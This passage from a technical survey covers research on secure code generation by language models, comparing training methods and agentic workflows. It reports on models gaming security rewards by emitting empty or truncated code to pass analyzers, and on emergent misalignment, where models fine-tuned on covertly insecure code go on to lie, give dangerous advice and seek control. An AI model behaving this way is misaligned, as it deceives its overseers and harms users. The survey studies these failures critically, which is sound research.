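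The detector can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the team's showcase example, a C++ function uses a batch number to decide where to store a value. The detector correctly reported that the function could write outside the permitted memory, but it said the function writes before checking whether the number is too large, when the check actually comes first. The more likely flaw is that the function never checks whether the number is negative.

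Reinforcement learning can tolerate some errors of this kind. The model attempts each task ten times and training compares the attempts with each other, so the detector's random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of tasks. But the model will learn any habit that the detector consistently approves by mistake.

### Why an empty program would win

If security were the only reward, training would teach the model to write nothing. An empty program contains no vulnerability, so it would earn as much as a correct repair, and more reliably. For example, if cleared programs earned 2 points and the detector cleared 60% of the model's serious attempts, those attempts would earn 1.2 points on average, while an empty program would earn 2 every time.

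*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments, a model rewarded only for code without detected flaws learned to produce empty code or comments.

Functional tests would prevent this, but writing good tests for 24,000 tasks is expensive. SecCoderX instead compares each new program with a reference, which is the program that the model wrote for the same task before security training. The full reward is

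$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer is a properly marked code block, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector clears the program, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the reference, measured in lines. It is −0.5 if the program is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
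- $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures from 0 to 1 how much of the reference's syntax tree reappears in the new program. A syntax tree represents the structure of code, such as its loops and function calls, and the comparison ignores the names of variables.

The last term of the equation depends on both security and similarity to the reference. It is zero if the detector finds the program vulnerable. If the detector clears the program, the term is a large bonus when the program resembles the reference and has a similar length, and a penalty when its length is very different.

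Suppose the reference is a 20-line user lookup that joins strings. The similarity values below are illustrative:

| New program | Security term alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joined string, 20 lines | 0 | 2.0 |
| Parameterized query, 20 lines, similarity 0.9 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Empty code block | 2 | −3.0 |
| Parameterized query, 12 lines, similarity 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Parameterized query with 11 lines of added checks, similarity 0.9 | 2 | −6.6 |

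The reward clearly favours a small repair over an empty program, but it gives some good programs low scores. The 12-line version might be a good simplification, but it scores lower than the vulnerable original. The last program keeps nearly all of the original code and adds checks, yet it scores even lower than the empty one. Its length score is negative, so its high similarity increases the penalty. Short functions are the most affected, since a six-line function can gain only three lines before this happens.

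The comparison also depends on the reference working. In the team's tests, the original models' functional scores averaged 39% to 57%, so many references were probably broken. The reward encourages the model to preserve the broken ones too.

### What SecCoderX achieved

Wu and colleagues trained three models, each on up to 1.2 million programs it wrote itself. They compared SecCoderX with ProSec and SafeCoder on CyberSecEval and CWEval, using the combined score from the ProSec re-test, which gives credit only to secure programs.

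| Model | Version | Cleared by CyberSecEval's analyzer | CWEval functional score | CWEval combined score | HumanEval+ pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Original | 64.5% | 42.5% | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| | SafeCoder | 79.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 34.9% |
| | ProSec | 77.0% | 27.4% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| | SecCoderX | 73.6% | 44.9% | 18.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Original | 62.4% | 59.1% | 30.4% | 75.0% |
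| | SafeCoder | 70.2% | 39.7% | 16.4% | 54.3% |
| | ProSec | 71.7% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 68.8% |
| | SecCoderX | 68.7% | 56.5% | 34.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original | 61.5% | 60.2% | 32.9% | 79.9% |
| | SafeCoder | 67.9% | 41.3% | 16.0% | 62.1% |
| | ProSec | 69.3% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 59.5% |
| | SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.1% | 34.3% | 82.7% |

Like ProSec, SafeCoder improved the analyzer's results but lowered every combined score. Quan and colleagues found the same pattern on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, where the 7B Qwen model's secure-pass rate fell from 28.9% to 19.2% with SafeCoder and to 23.1% with DiSCo, the data used for LPO.

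SecCoderX avoided most of this damage, and pass rates on HumanEval+ rose for all three models. Its security gains were modest. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the combined score rose by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of about 10% is the improvement relative to low starting scores. On CWEval alone, CodeLlama's combined score fell slightly and the 7B Qwen model gained 1.4 points, equivalent to fewer than two programs out of 119. The 14B Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 41.8% without SecCoderX training, compared with 35.8% for the 7B model with it, so a developer who could run the larger model would gain more by switching.

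Some of the improvement the analyzer measured may be cosmetic. In one published example, a C function adds a slash to a string. The original version reserves enough memory and then copies the text with `strcpy` and `strcat`, which don't check the size of the destination. The team calls this vulnerable because another part of the program could lengthen the string after the memory is reserved but before the text is copied. The trained model's version measures the string once and copies exactly that many characters, which is more careful, but both versions are safe in ordinary use.

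The detector accounted for most of the gain. Removing its term from the reward lowered the 7B model's average combined score from 35.8% to 33.2%, close to the original 32.5%. Removing the syntax-tree term lowered the functional score by 5.6 points, as expected, but raised the combined score by half a point because more programs were secure.

### Other rewards for secure code

Yao and colleagues' method, REAL, uses a static analyzer and unit tests. The analyzer reports a flaw if user input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database call, without a safeguard. The reward is a weighted average of the analyzer's result and the share of unit tests passed, or −1 if the program doesn't run. Both parts are necessary. On a set of database tasks, training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on unit tests alone cut the share of programs that passed the analyzer from 88% to 6%. With both rewards, 86% of programs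 worked and passed the analyzer, up from 59%. However, the same analyzer supplied the reward and graded the results. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), Le, Jang and colleagues trained the same model with different security rewards and measured secure-pass rates on separate tests. The rate was 57.1% with REAL's analyzer, 54.5% with the step-by-step scoring model from *SecCodePRM* (2026), and 68.7% with a reward based on running attacks.

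SecCoderX and REAL score security for the program as a whole, while Quan and colleagues also give a bonus for each token that their teacher model marks as secure. In the user lookup, the placeholder and the separate argument might earn the bonus, but `return row` would not. This feedback is more precise, but it depends on the teacher's knowledge of security. The total bonus also grows with the number of marked tokens, whereas the penalty for a vulnerability does not grow with the program's length, so a program with many defensive checks could earn a high reward despite a serious flaw. But without the bonus, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the 7B Qwen model's secure-pass rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks by about two points instead of raising it. General coding scores did not fall for any of the three models tested.

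A security reward also needs tasks on which the model sometimes writes insecure code. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model on programming-contest problems, with 60% of the reward for function and 40% for a clean report from Bandit. Because few programs passed any tests, they gave partial credit to those that ran or printed something. In a pilot evaluation with 20 problems per model, Bandit found nothing in any output, even from the model that had received no reinforcement learning. The security score was therefore always 1, so training could not improve it. Only one program in the whole evaluation passed any test, but every model's average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41, of which the security term contributed 0.40.

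## Whether trained security holds up under stricter tests, reworded prompts and later fine-tuning

SVEN and SafeCoder measured security with CodeQL and tested functional correctness on other, simpler problems. Two independent groups later checked both on the same programs and got far worse results. Only one group also tested the models without security training, so we can't tell from the other group's results whether the training did harm or the tests were hard.

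Trained security also has to hold up when users phrase requests differently and when companies fine-tune the model again on their own data, as they often do. Fewer studies cover these problems, and most of the evidence on later fine-tuning comes from models that never had security training.

### Security gained by deleting code

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that work at inference, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of tokens as it writes. PromSec scans a finished program, repairs it with a separate neural network, and turns the repaired program into a new prompt. It repeats this until the scanner reports no vulnerabilities.

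The group applied the methods to five open models, including CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using more than 2,300 Python tasks from the benchmarks BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT. Unit tests checked whether each program worked. A program counted as secure only if none of three analyzers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) reported a problem.

CodeQL alone would have been useless for comparing the trained and untrained models, because it cleared nearly all the code from both. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample by hand, and their table lists 21 vulnerable programs. CodeQL caught 2 of them, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model used as a judge, caught all 21 but also flagged all 21 safe programs.

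On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the secure-pass rate below that of the untrained models. The group also tried a more lenient score that gives partial credit:

$$\text{SAFE} = s \cdot \frac{e^{p} - 1}{e - 1}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the analyzers report nothing and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A program that passes half of its tests and has no analyzer reports scores 0.38. The same three methods lowered this score too.

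CodeGuard+ raised both scores for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered them for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It also had an advantage, because the researchers chose which weaknesses it should avoid using the analyzers' reports on the untrained models' code. PromSec could also run on commercial models, but it lowered the secure-pass rate from 37.7% to 35.6% for GPT-4o and from 32.2% to 24.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

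Much of the damage was to programs that had nothing wrong with them. The table shows what share of each untrained model's secure, working BigCodeBench programs stopped working under each method:

| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% | 34% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% | 17% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% | 40% | 70% |
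| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% | 9% | 62% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% | 58% | not tested |

To find out why, Dai and colleagues read the programs that had gone from working but insecure to broken but "secure". They did this for DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, where the untrained model had written about 146 working programs with reported flaws. SVEN turned 69 of these into broken programs in which the analyzers found no flaws. Of those 69, 52 left out the code related to the vulnerability and 6 were junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. PromSec broke 63 programs in this way, 58 of them by leaving out code. SafeCoder broke only 20, of which 12 had code missing and 5 still contained a vulnerability that the analyzers had missed.

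When any of the four methods turned a working, insecure program into a broken one that passed, it most often did so by deleting code, whether the method changed the model or worked at inference. But the inspection covers only one model and one benchmark, and SafeCoder did this much less than SVEN or PromSec.

### Requiring several checks to agree

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both function and security. SVEN and SafeCoder each made ten attempts at 67 code-completion tasks. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o also judged the programs, and the paper describes its strictest measure as a consensus of all of these checks. The table gives the share of attempts that each check accepted:

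| Method | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o | Unit tests | Reported consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 15.5% |

The paper's headline comparison is between an analyzer and the consensus. By that measure SafeCoder falls from 54.6% to 10.2%, SVEN from 66.3% to 7.0%, and PromSec from 98.5% to 15.5%. (The text attributes SafeCoder's 54.6% to CodeQL, but the table shows it is Bandit's figure.)

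The consensus figures can't match the paper's definition. A program that passes every check must also pass the unit tests, so the consensus rate can't be higher than the unit-test rate, yet it is for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it almost exactly matches the rate from GPT-4o alone. The headline numbers for these two therefore mostly reflect GPT-4o's classifications, and Dai and colleagues found that language models used as judges raise many false alarms. A true consensus would be at most 5.8% for SVEN, 3.0% for SafeCoder and 13.3% for PromSec.

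The unit tests can fail code that works and is secure. PromSec, for example, produced such a script for creating an encryption key, but it failed because the task had asked for a function with a particular name. Tessa and colleagues also counted empty responses as failures, and SVEN and SafeCoder returned nothing in more than a fifth of their attempts.

Tessa and colleagues did not run the untrained models through this joint test. The drop from 54.6% to 3.0% or 10.2% comes from judging the same SafeCoder programs in two ways, so it shows how much an analyzer can overstate security, but not that training made the models worse. SVEN's base models were weak, and they might have scored in single digits without SVEN too.

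Only studies with an untrained baseline can provide evidence that training does harm. Dai and colleagues' results are one example, and the SecCoderX team's re-test of SafeCoder and ProSec is another. In a third, the PurpCode paper, Liu and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen2.5-14B, which had a secure-pass rate of 48% on CWEval's Python tasks before training. SafeCoder lowered the rate to 20% and ProSec raised it to 56%.

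SafeCoder also cut this model's HumanEval+ pass rate from 79.9% to 48.8%, and the share of harmless requests it answered on one test from 86.8% to 23.2%. This may be partly because Qwen2.5-14B was already a finished assistant, while SafeCoder was designed for use during instruction tuning. Still, the evidence against SafeCoder is fairly consistent. The evidence on ProSec is mixed, since its improvement here amounts to about two programs out of 25, and the SecCoderX team found that it lowered CWEval scores for all three models.

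### Reworded prompts

Tessa and colleagues also changed the comments that accompany each coding task, without changing the task itself. They first repeated the developers' own tests, with CodeQL as the judge:

| Change to the prompt | SVEN, secure | SafeCoder, secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 89.0% |
| Comments that dismiss security precautions | about 81% | 80.6% |
| An informal question from a student | about 85% | 86.3% |
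| A single comment, as a short question | about 92% | 86.4% |

The paper's description of these as small changes that a developer might make by accident is only partly true. Comments that dismiss precautions are close to a request for insecure code, and a model that follows instructions will tend to comply. The student questions aren't neutral either, because the team told GPT-4o to write questions that could plausibly lead a model to the flaw. The short question is the closest to an innocent rewording, and it lowered the score by 2 to 3 points.

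SVEN's second prefix steers the model towards vulnerable code, but comments that dismiss precautions raised the share of secure code with this prefix from 35.2% to 46.3%. The same comments moved the results for both prefixes back towards the middle, which suggests that unfamiliar wording weakens the prefixes' influence in general.

In the joint test, the student questions had a larger effect. SafeCoder returned a program in 45.7% of attempts, down from 73.4%, and the share that passed the unit tests fell from 3.0% to 1.3%. SVEN's share fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. These shares are tiny, as 1.3% is about 9 programs out of 670. The reported consensus is again unreliable, since with comments that dismiss precautions it rose for SVEN from 7.0% to 9.3%, while the share that passed the unit tests fell to 1.3%.

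Rewording the prompts didn't seem to make PromSec's code less secure, and its security rate as measured by Bandit rose with every change. Tessa and colleagues suggest this is because confusing prompts trigger more rounds of repair. But the share of PromSec's programs that didn't work also rose, from 60% to between 71% and 76%.

Tessa and colleagues don't report how much security a model without security training loses under the same rewordings. If CodeLlama without SafeCoder also lost 8 points when the comments dismissed precautions, the loss would come from how models respond to prompts, and SafeCoder would have failed to prevent it rather than caused it.

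### Newer methods

The re-evaluations' findings may not hold for newer methods and models, because SVEN and SafeCoder date from 2023 and 2024 and both re-evaluations used small or old models. SecPI, SecCoderX and the token-level rewards of Quan and colleagues have all been tested on CWEval, which includes functional tests that a program with deleted code would fail. SecPI raised the secure-pass rate of all four of its models on CWEval, so the criticism that trained models only look secure to an analyzer doesn't apply to it.

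The evidence that trained security holds up is weaker for reworded prompts. Wang and colleagues measured SecPI's improvement with the standard prompt, and *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* defines SecCoderX's goal as secure code under "non-adversarial prompts". Neither paper's main results show what happens when a user writes in an unusual style or plays down security.

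Liu and colleagues gave PurpCode a tougher test, using 1,000 of the university teams' adversarial conversations, each up to five turns long. They had trained it partly on prompts disguised or reworded to draw out vulnerable code. PurpCode's code was secure in 77.6% of the conversations, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the other models. In a comparison of training methods on Qwen2.5-14B, the model without security training scored 47.9%, ProSec 58.0%, SafeCoder 67.9% and PurpCode 79.3%.

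This is the best evidence that trained security can withstand hostile wording, and it includes a baseline. But security was measured only with CodeGuru, the analyzer that had also supplied PurpCode's training reward, and nobody checked whether the programs worked. SafeCoder also did well on this test, yet elsewhere it made the same model write many fewer working programs, so a good result here may come with a similar loss.

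*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* also used reworded prompts to test model editing, a different technique that makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) changed the tasks instead of the wording. It found that the benefits of fine-tuning often carried over to new code involving the same CWEs, but unevenly across models and languages, and it tested only three new scenarios.

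### Fine-tuning on harmless text

A company that adopts a security-trained model may fine-tune it again, for instance on its customer-service messages. That training doesn't reinforce parameterized queries, so the model could use them less often afterward.

Qilong Wu, Taoran Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 2,000 online comments unrelated to code, then had the models solve HumanEval problems. Fine-tuning on harmless comments raised the rate of reported vulnerabilities by 16% in relative terms, and fine-tuning on toxic comments raised it by 34%.

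The 16% is an average of widely varying results. Adding up the published warning rates for the six runs on harmless comments gives changes ranging from roughly zero to 78%. One Qwen run with a higher learning rate produced the 78%, and the other five runs average about 8%.

The measure is also imprecise. Qilong Wu and colleagues added Bandit's security warnings to those of Pylint, a general checker for Python errors, after turning off several Pylint warnings unrelated to security. Pylint produced most of the warnings about the original models' code, for both models. HumanEval's problems also offer few opportunities for a real vulnerability. The study shows that training on unrelated text can make code somewhat messier and perhaps less secure. It doesn't show how quickly security training wears off, because neither model had received any.

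No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on ordinary data after securing it with a method such as SafeCoder or SecPI. This gap is serious because the main practical argument for training is that the security it adds lasts.

Later training doesn't always reduce security. *HardSecBench* (2026) compared two series of models specialized in hardware code with the general models they came from. Both specialized series wrote more secure code in the hardware language Verilog, though one was only slightly better.

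Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse requests for malicious code. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that harmful training data from outside programming can have this effect. Refusing such requests is separate from writing secure code, such as parameterized queries, and a model could lose either ability without losing the other.

### Misbehaviour far outside coding

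In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer ordinary programming requests with vulnerable code, without telling the user about the flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

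*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes two controls that Betley and colleagues used. They trained one set of models on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither set showed the effect, so it seemed to depend on the model giving people flawed code they hadn't asked for, rather than on fine-tuning on code, or even insecure code, as such.

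*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Its size depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing the answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two training runs, and three others showed it in one. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion parameters, so the small models used in most studies of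 secure code may be less at risk than the largest ones.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to distrust reassuring results of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Even after later training on 10,000 harmless conversations, code-related cues could bring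 the misalignment back.

The same study casts doubt on one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to internal features that correspond to a misaligned character, and reports the effect in models with and without earlier safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a predictable result of how training generalizes from particular data, not a change of character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open, partly because the two accounts are based on different models and data. It also reports that models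 trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

### Vulnerable code as the answer to avoid

SafeCoder, ProSec and LPO all use vulnerable programs in training, but they train models to avoid writing such code. They may therefore not have the same effect as the training by Betley and colleagues, which taught models to imitate vulnerable code.

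The losses make the difference clear. Let $u = \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ be the log probability of the vulnerable program $y^-$. Imitation has the loss $-u$, and ProSec's loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the secure program's lead over the vulnerable one, minus the margin. Their slopes with respect to $u$ are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{imitate}}}{\partial u} = -1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{SimPO}}}{\partial u} = \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\,\sigma(-z) > 0$$

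Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so imitating vulnerable code raises the probability of an SQL query built by joining strings, while ProSec lowers it. If emergent misalignment arises because a model learns to act like an assistant that harms its users, training it to reject vulnerable code should, if anything, teach it the opposite.

That argument is plausible, but no published study appears to have tested it directly by training a model with vulnerable code as the rejected answer and then asking it the questions from *Emergent Misalignment*. The closest experiment, in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), used medical and financial advice instead of code. Puri and Prakash trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound answers, with the harmful answer marked as better. Models trained to imitate the harmful answers gave misaligned replies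 to 1.2% to 8% of the general questions. Models trained on the same pairs with the preference method DPO gave no misaligned replies out of 800.

The training method evidently matters, since DPO did not cause visible misalignment even when it trained models to prefer harmful answers. It did raise the share of test pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B favoured harmful advice from 25% to about 70%. The lack of visible misalignment may not carry over to ProSec, because ProSec's SimPO loss, unlike DPO, doesn't measure each answer's probability relative to the original model.

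A more realistic danger is flawed programs that a developer has labelled as secure, because the model does imitate those. Some of DiSCo's "secure" programs were still flawed after revision, and SecPI's team didn't test the programs its teacher model wrote. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment under coding cues when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. But their insecure examples all concealed a flaw from the user, while those in DiSCo are mostly failed repairs, and the controls in *Emergent Misalignment* suggest that such context matters.

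PurpCode provides limited evidence about models trained against vulnerable code. It compares versions of Qwen2.5-14B on two tests that ask for help with cyberattacks. SafeCoder left the share of safe responses almost unchanged on both. ProSec lowered it from 99.1% to 82.5% on one test, but on the other it rose slightly, from 96.1% to 96.7%. Because these tests cover only cyberattacks, they can't reveal broad misalignment. ProSec's drop may simply be because its training never rewards a refusal, since both answers in each training pair are programs.

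## SCGAgent and other workflows that secure code at inference

Methods such as SafeCoder need access to a model's weights, which the makers of the strongest models don't release. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some models, including the GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, but such services accept only training examples and don't let customers supply a custom loss function with masks, as SafeCoder requires. An agentic workflow only has to send prompts and read answers, so it works with closed models too.

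Most secure-coding workflows draft, check and repair a program, and also try to identify the weaknesses that code for the task is likely to have. They differ mainly in where they get their security advice and whether they check the program by running it or only by reading its code.

### SCGAgent, step by step

In *SCGAgent*, Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model the way one would teach a junior programmer. They wrote several guidelines for each common CWE, drawing partly on CERT's secure-coding standards. One guideline is never to convert text to a number with C's `atoi`, but to use `strtol` instead. A careful programmer can use `atoi` safely with extra checks, but `strtol` has error handling built in.

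A prompt with all the guidelines overwhelmed the model and made its code much worse. SCGAgent therefore selects guidelines and applies them one at a time:

1. The model drafts the program and writes unit tests from the task description.
2. SCGAgent runs the tests. After a failure, the model judges whether the task really requires passing them. If so, it revises the code, and if not, it writes new tests. This can happen up to three times.
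3. The model lists CWEs that the draft might contain, and SCGAgent looks up the guidelines for them.
4. For each guideline, the model judges whether it is relevant and, if so, makes a minimal change to follow it. SCGAgent then repeats step 2.

The unit tests check only whether the program functions correctly. No step in the loop attacks the program, so its security depends on the model finding and following the right guidelines.

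One CWEval task is to write a C function that joins a web address and a user ID. Given `https://example.com/api/user` and `aBc123`, it should return `https://example.com/api/user/aBc123`. Claude Sonnet 3.7's first draft rejected only empty IDs, so a visitor could submit an ID such as `../admin` and make the server request a page the programmer never intended. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

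SCGAgent supplied a guideline to treat all input as malicious and accept only what matches a valid pattern. The model then allowed only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores in the ID. The code was now secure but failed some of the model's own unit tests, so the model also allowed periods, tildes and at signs. Saul and colleagues present the result as working and secure, but the published check would accept the ID `..`, which many web clients interpret as an instruction to go up one level. Unless another part of the function rejects that ID, the code still has a small vulnerability.

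### Results on Sonnet 3.7 and other models

Saul and colleagues tested SCGAgent on CWEval's 31 C tasks, with five programs per task. They report that it preserved nearly 98% of Sonnet 3.7's functionality and improved security by about 25%, both relative to the model's original scores. The pass rate fell from 87.1% to 85.2%, and the secure-pass rate rose by 14.9 percentage points.

| Model | Secure-pass rate, direct prompt | With a security reminder | With SCGAgent | Pass rate, direct prompt → SCGAgent |
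|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60.6% | 61.9% | 75.5% | 87.1% → 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 63.9% | 56.1% | 87.1% → 75.5% |
| o1 | 60.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 89.0% → 85.8% |
| o4-mini | 67.1% | 74.8% | 69.7% | 89.0% → 74.8% |

With SCGAgent's many-step workflow, Sonnet 3.7 without extended reasoning did about as well as the best reasoning model in the study, o4-mini with a one-sentence reminder added to its prompt. SCGAgent led by one program out of 155.

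For GPT-4o and o4-mini, the reminder alone worked better than SCGAgent. Saul and colleagues suspect that these models wrote worse unit tests. That explanation fits GPT-4o, whose tests passed more than half of its broken programs, while Sonnet's passed fewer than a third. It doesn't fit o1, whose tests agreed with CWEval's on 85% of programs, compared with 75% for Sonnet's. About 77% of o1's working programs were secure with either SCGAgent or the reminder, so the guidelines seem to have added little.

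### Which parts of SCGAgent mattered

Saul and colleagues also tested partial versions of the workflow with Sonnet 3.7, and versions that received correct information in place of the model's guesses:

| Version | Pass rate | Secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Descriptions of likely CWEs | 87.1% | 59.1% |
| Guidelines, no unit tests | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Guidelines, revising only the code after failed tests | 72.0% | 63.4% |
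| Full SCGAgent | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| Full SCGAgent, given the correct CWE | 89.2% | 81.7% |
| Full SCGAgent, given the correct CWE and CWEval's functional tests | 95.7% | 84.9% |

Guidelines that told the model what to do about a weakness helped, but a description of the weakness alone did not. The guidelines also caused the model to break some programs, and adding unit tests at first made this worse. The model wrote tests that used wrong file paths, called libraries incorrectly or checked for things the task didn't require, and it then broke working code to pass them. Letting the model replace the tests solved much of the problem, although about a quarter of working programs still failed the final tests.

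The last two rows show how much the results could improve with better information. Sonnet 3.7 listed an average of three CWEs per program, but only 45% of its lists included the CWE that the task targets. A developer whose project already has good tests might get some of the benefit shown in the last row.

Saul and colleagues don't report how many model calls or tokens SCGAgent uses. Based on their algorithm, it would make 15 calls for a task with six relevant guidelines if every test passed immediately, and 57 if the tests kept failing.

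### AutoSafeCoder: looking for crashes

An earlier workflow, *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024), did try to make each program fail. It gives GPT-4o three roles, called agents. A coding agent writes the program. A "static analyzer agent", which is a language model and not a tool like CodeQL, reads the program and reports weaknesses for up to four rounds of repair. A fuzzing agent then runs the program on many inputs to look for crashes. The model proposes the first inputs, and ordinary code alters them, for example by shuffling the letters in a string.

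On SecurityEval's 121 Python tasks, Bandit flagged 44 of the workflow's programs, compared with 59 of GPT-4o's. More than half of those 44 contained code injection flaws. Nunez and colleagues say the workflow doesn't compromise functionality, but the pass rate on HumanEval fell from 90.9% to 87.8%. They didn't test whether the SecurityEval programs worked, so some of the improvement could come from deleted code, as it did for PromSec.

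The analyzer agent never approved 39 of the programs. The fuzzing agent processed only 65, partly because of incompatible software dependencies, and led to repairs in five. Running a program helps only if the test can recognize a successful attack, and crashes are a poor sign of most flaws in SecurityEval. After a successful SQL injection, for instance, the user lookup returns every user and exits normally. Saul and colleagues point out that fuzzing mainly suits memory errors, which are rare in Python.

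### MACGEN: separate roles and short messages

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, modelled their workflow on the secure software development lifecycle, the practice of considering security at every stage of a project. It has four agents:

- A planner writes a short plan of what the program should do, from which the code generator writes a draft.
- A security advisor looks for ways to attack the draft. If it finds none, the workflow stops. Otherwise it retrieves advice from published standards, including those of CERT and the web-security organisation OWASP, and turns it into guidelines for this task.
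- The code generator writes the program again, following the plan and the guidelines.
- A reviewer examines function and security separately and can request up to two revisions.

A syntax check is the only automatic tool. The reviewer judges the program by reading it, and no agent runs it.

Each MACGEN agent receives only the finished plan, guidelines, code or feedback that it needs. In the earlier workflow *INDICT* (2024), a safety critic and a helpfulness critic share one long dialogue. Yu and colleagues show a case in which the helpfulness critic read the safety critic's comments, began discussing security too, and missed an ordinary bug. When MACGEN's agents saw the full context instead of short messages, GPT-4o-mini's secure-pass rate on CWEval fell from 66.4% to 46.2%. GPT-4o lost less than two points on CWEval but almost nine on BaxBench. On 25 Python tasks, MACGEN used about a sixth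 as many tokens as INDICT.

Across six models, MACGEN raised the secure-pass rate on CWEval by 19.6 points on average. The secure shares below follow from the other two rates:

| Benchmark and model | Version | Pass rate | Secure-pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | Direct prompt | 80.7% | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| | MACGEN | 79.8% | 70.6% | 88.4% |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | Direct prompt | 45.7% | 21.2% | 46.4% |
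| | MACGEN | 49.7% | 31.1% | 62.6% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1 | Direct prompt | 45.2% | 35.7% | 79.1% |
| | MACGEN | 62.5% | 51.5% | 82.4% |
| BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct prompt | 58.2% | 42.4% | 72.8% |
| | MACGEN | 79.3% | 61.2% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o improved mostly by writing more secure code, while the two newer models improved mostly by writing more programs that worked. If Sonnet 5's secure share had stayed at 72.8%, its higher pass rate alone would have raised the secure-pass rate to about 58%. With the same model, INDICT reached 59.7%, a difference of only six out of 392 programs from MACGEN's higher result.

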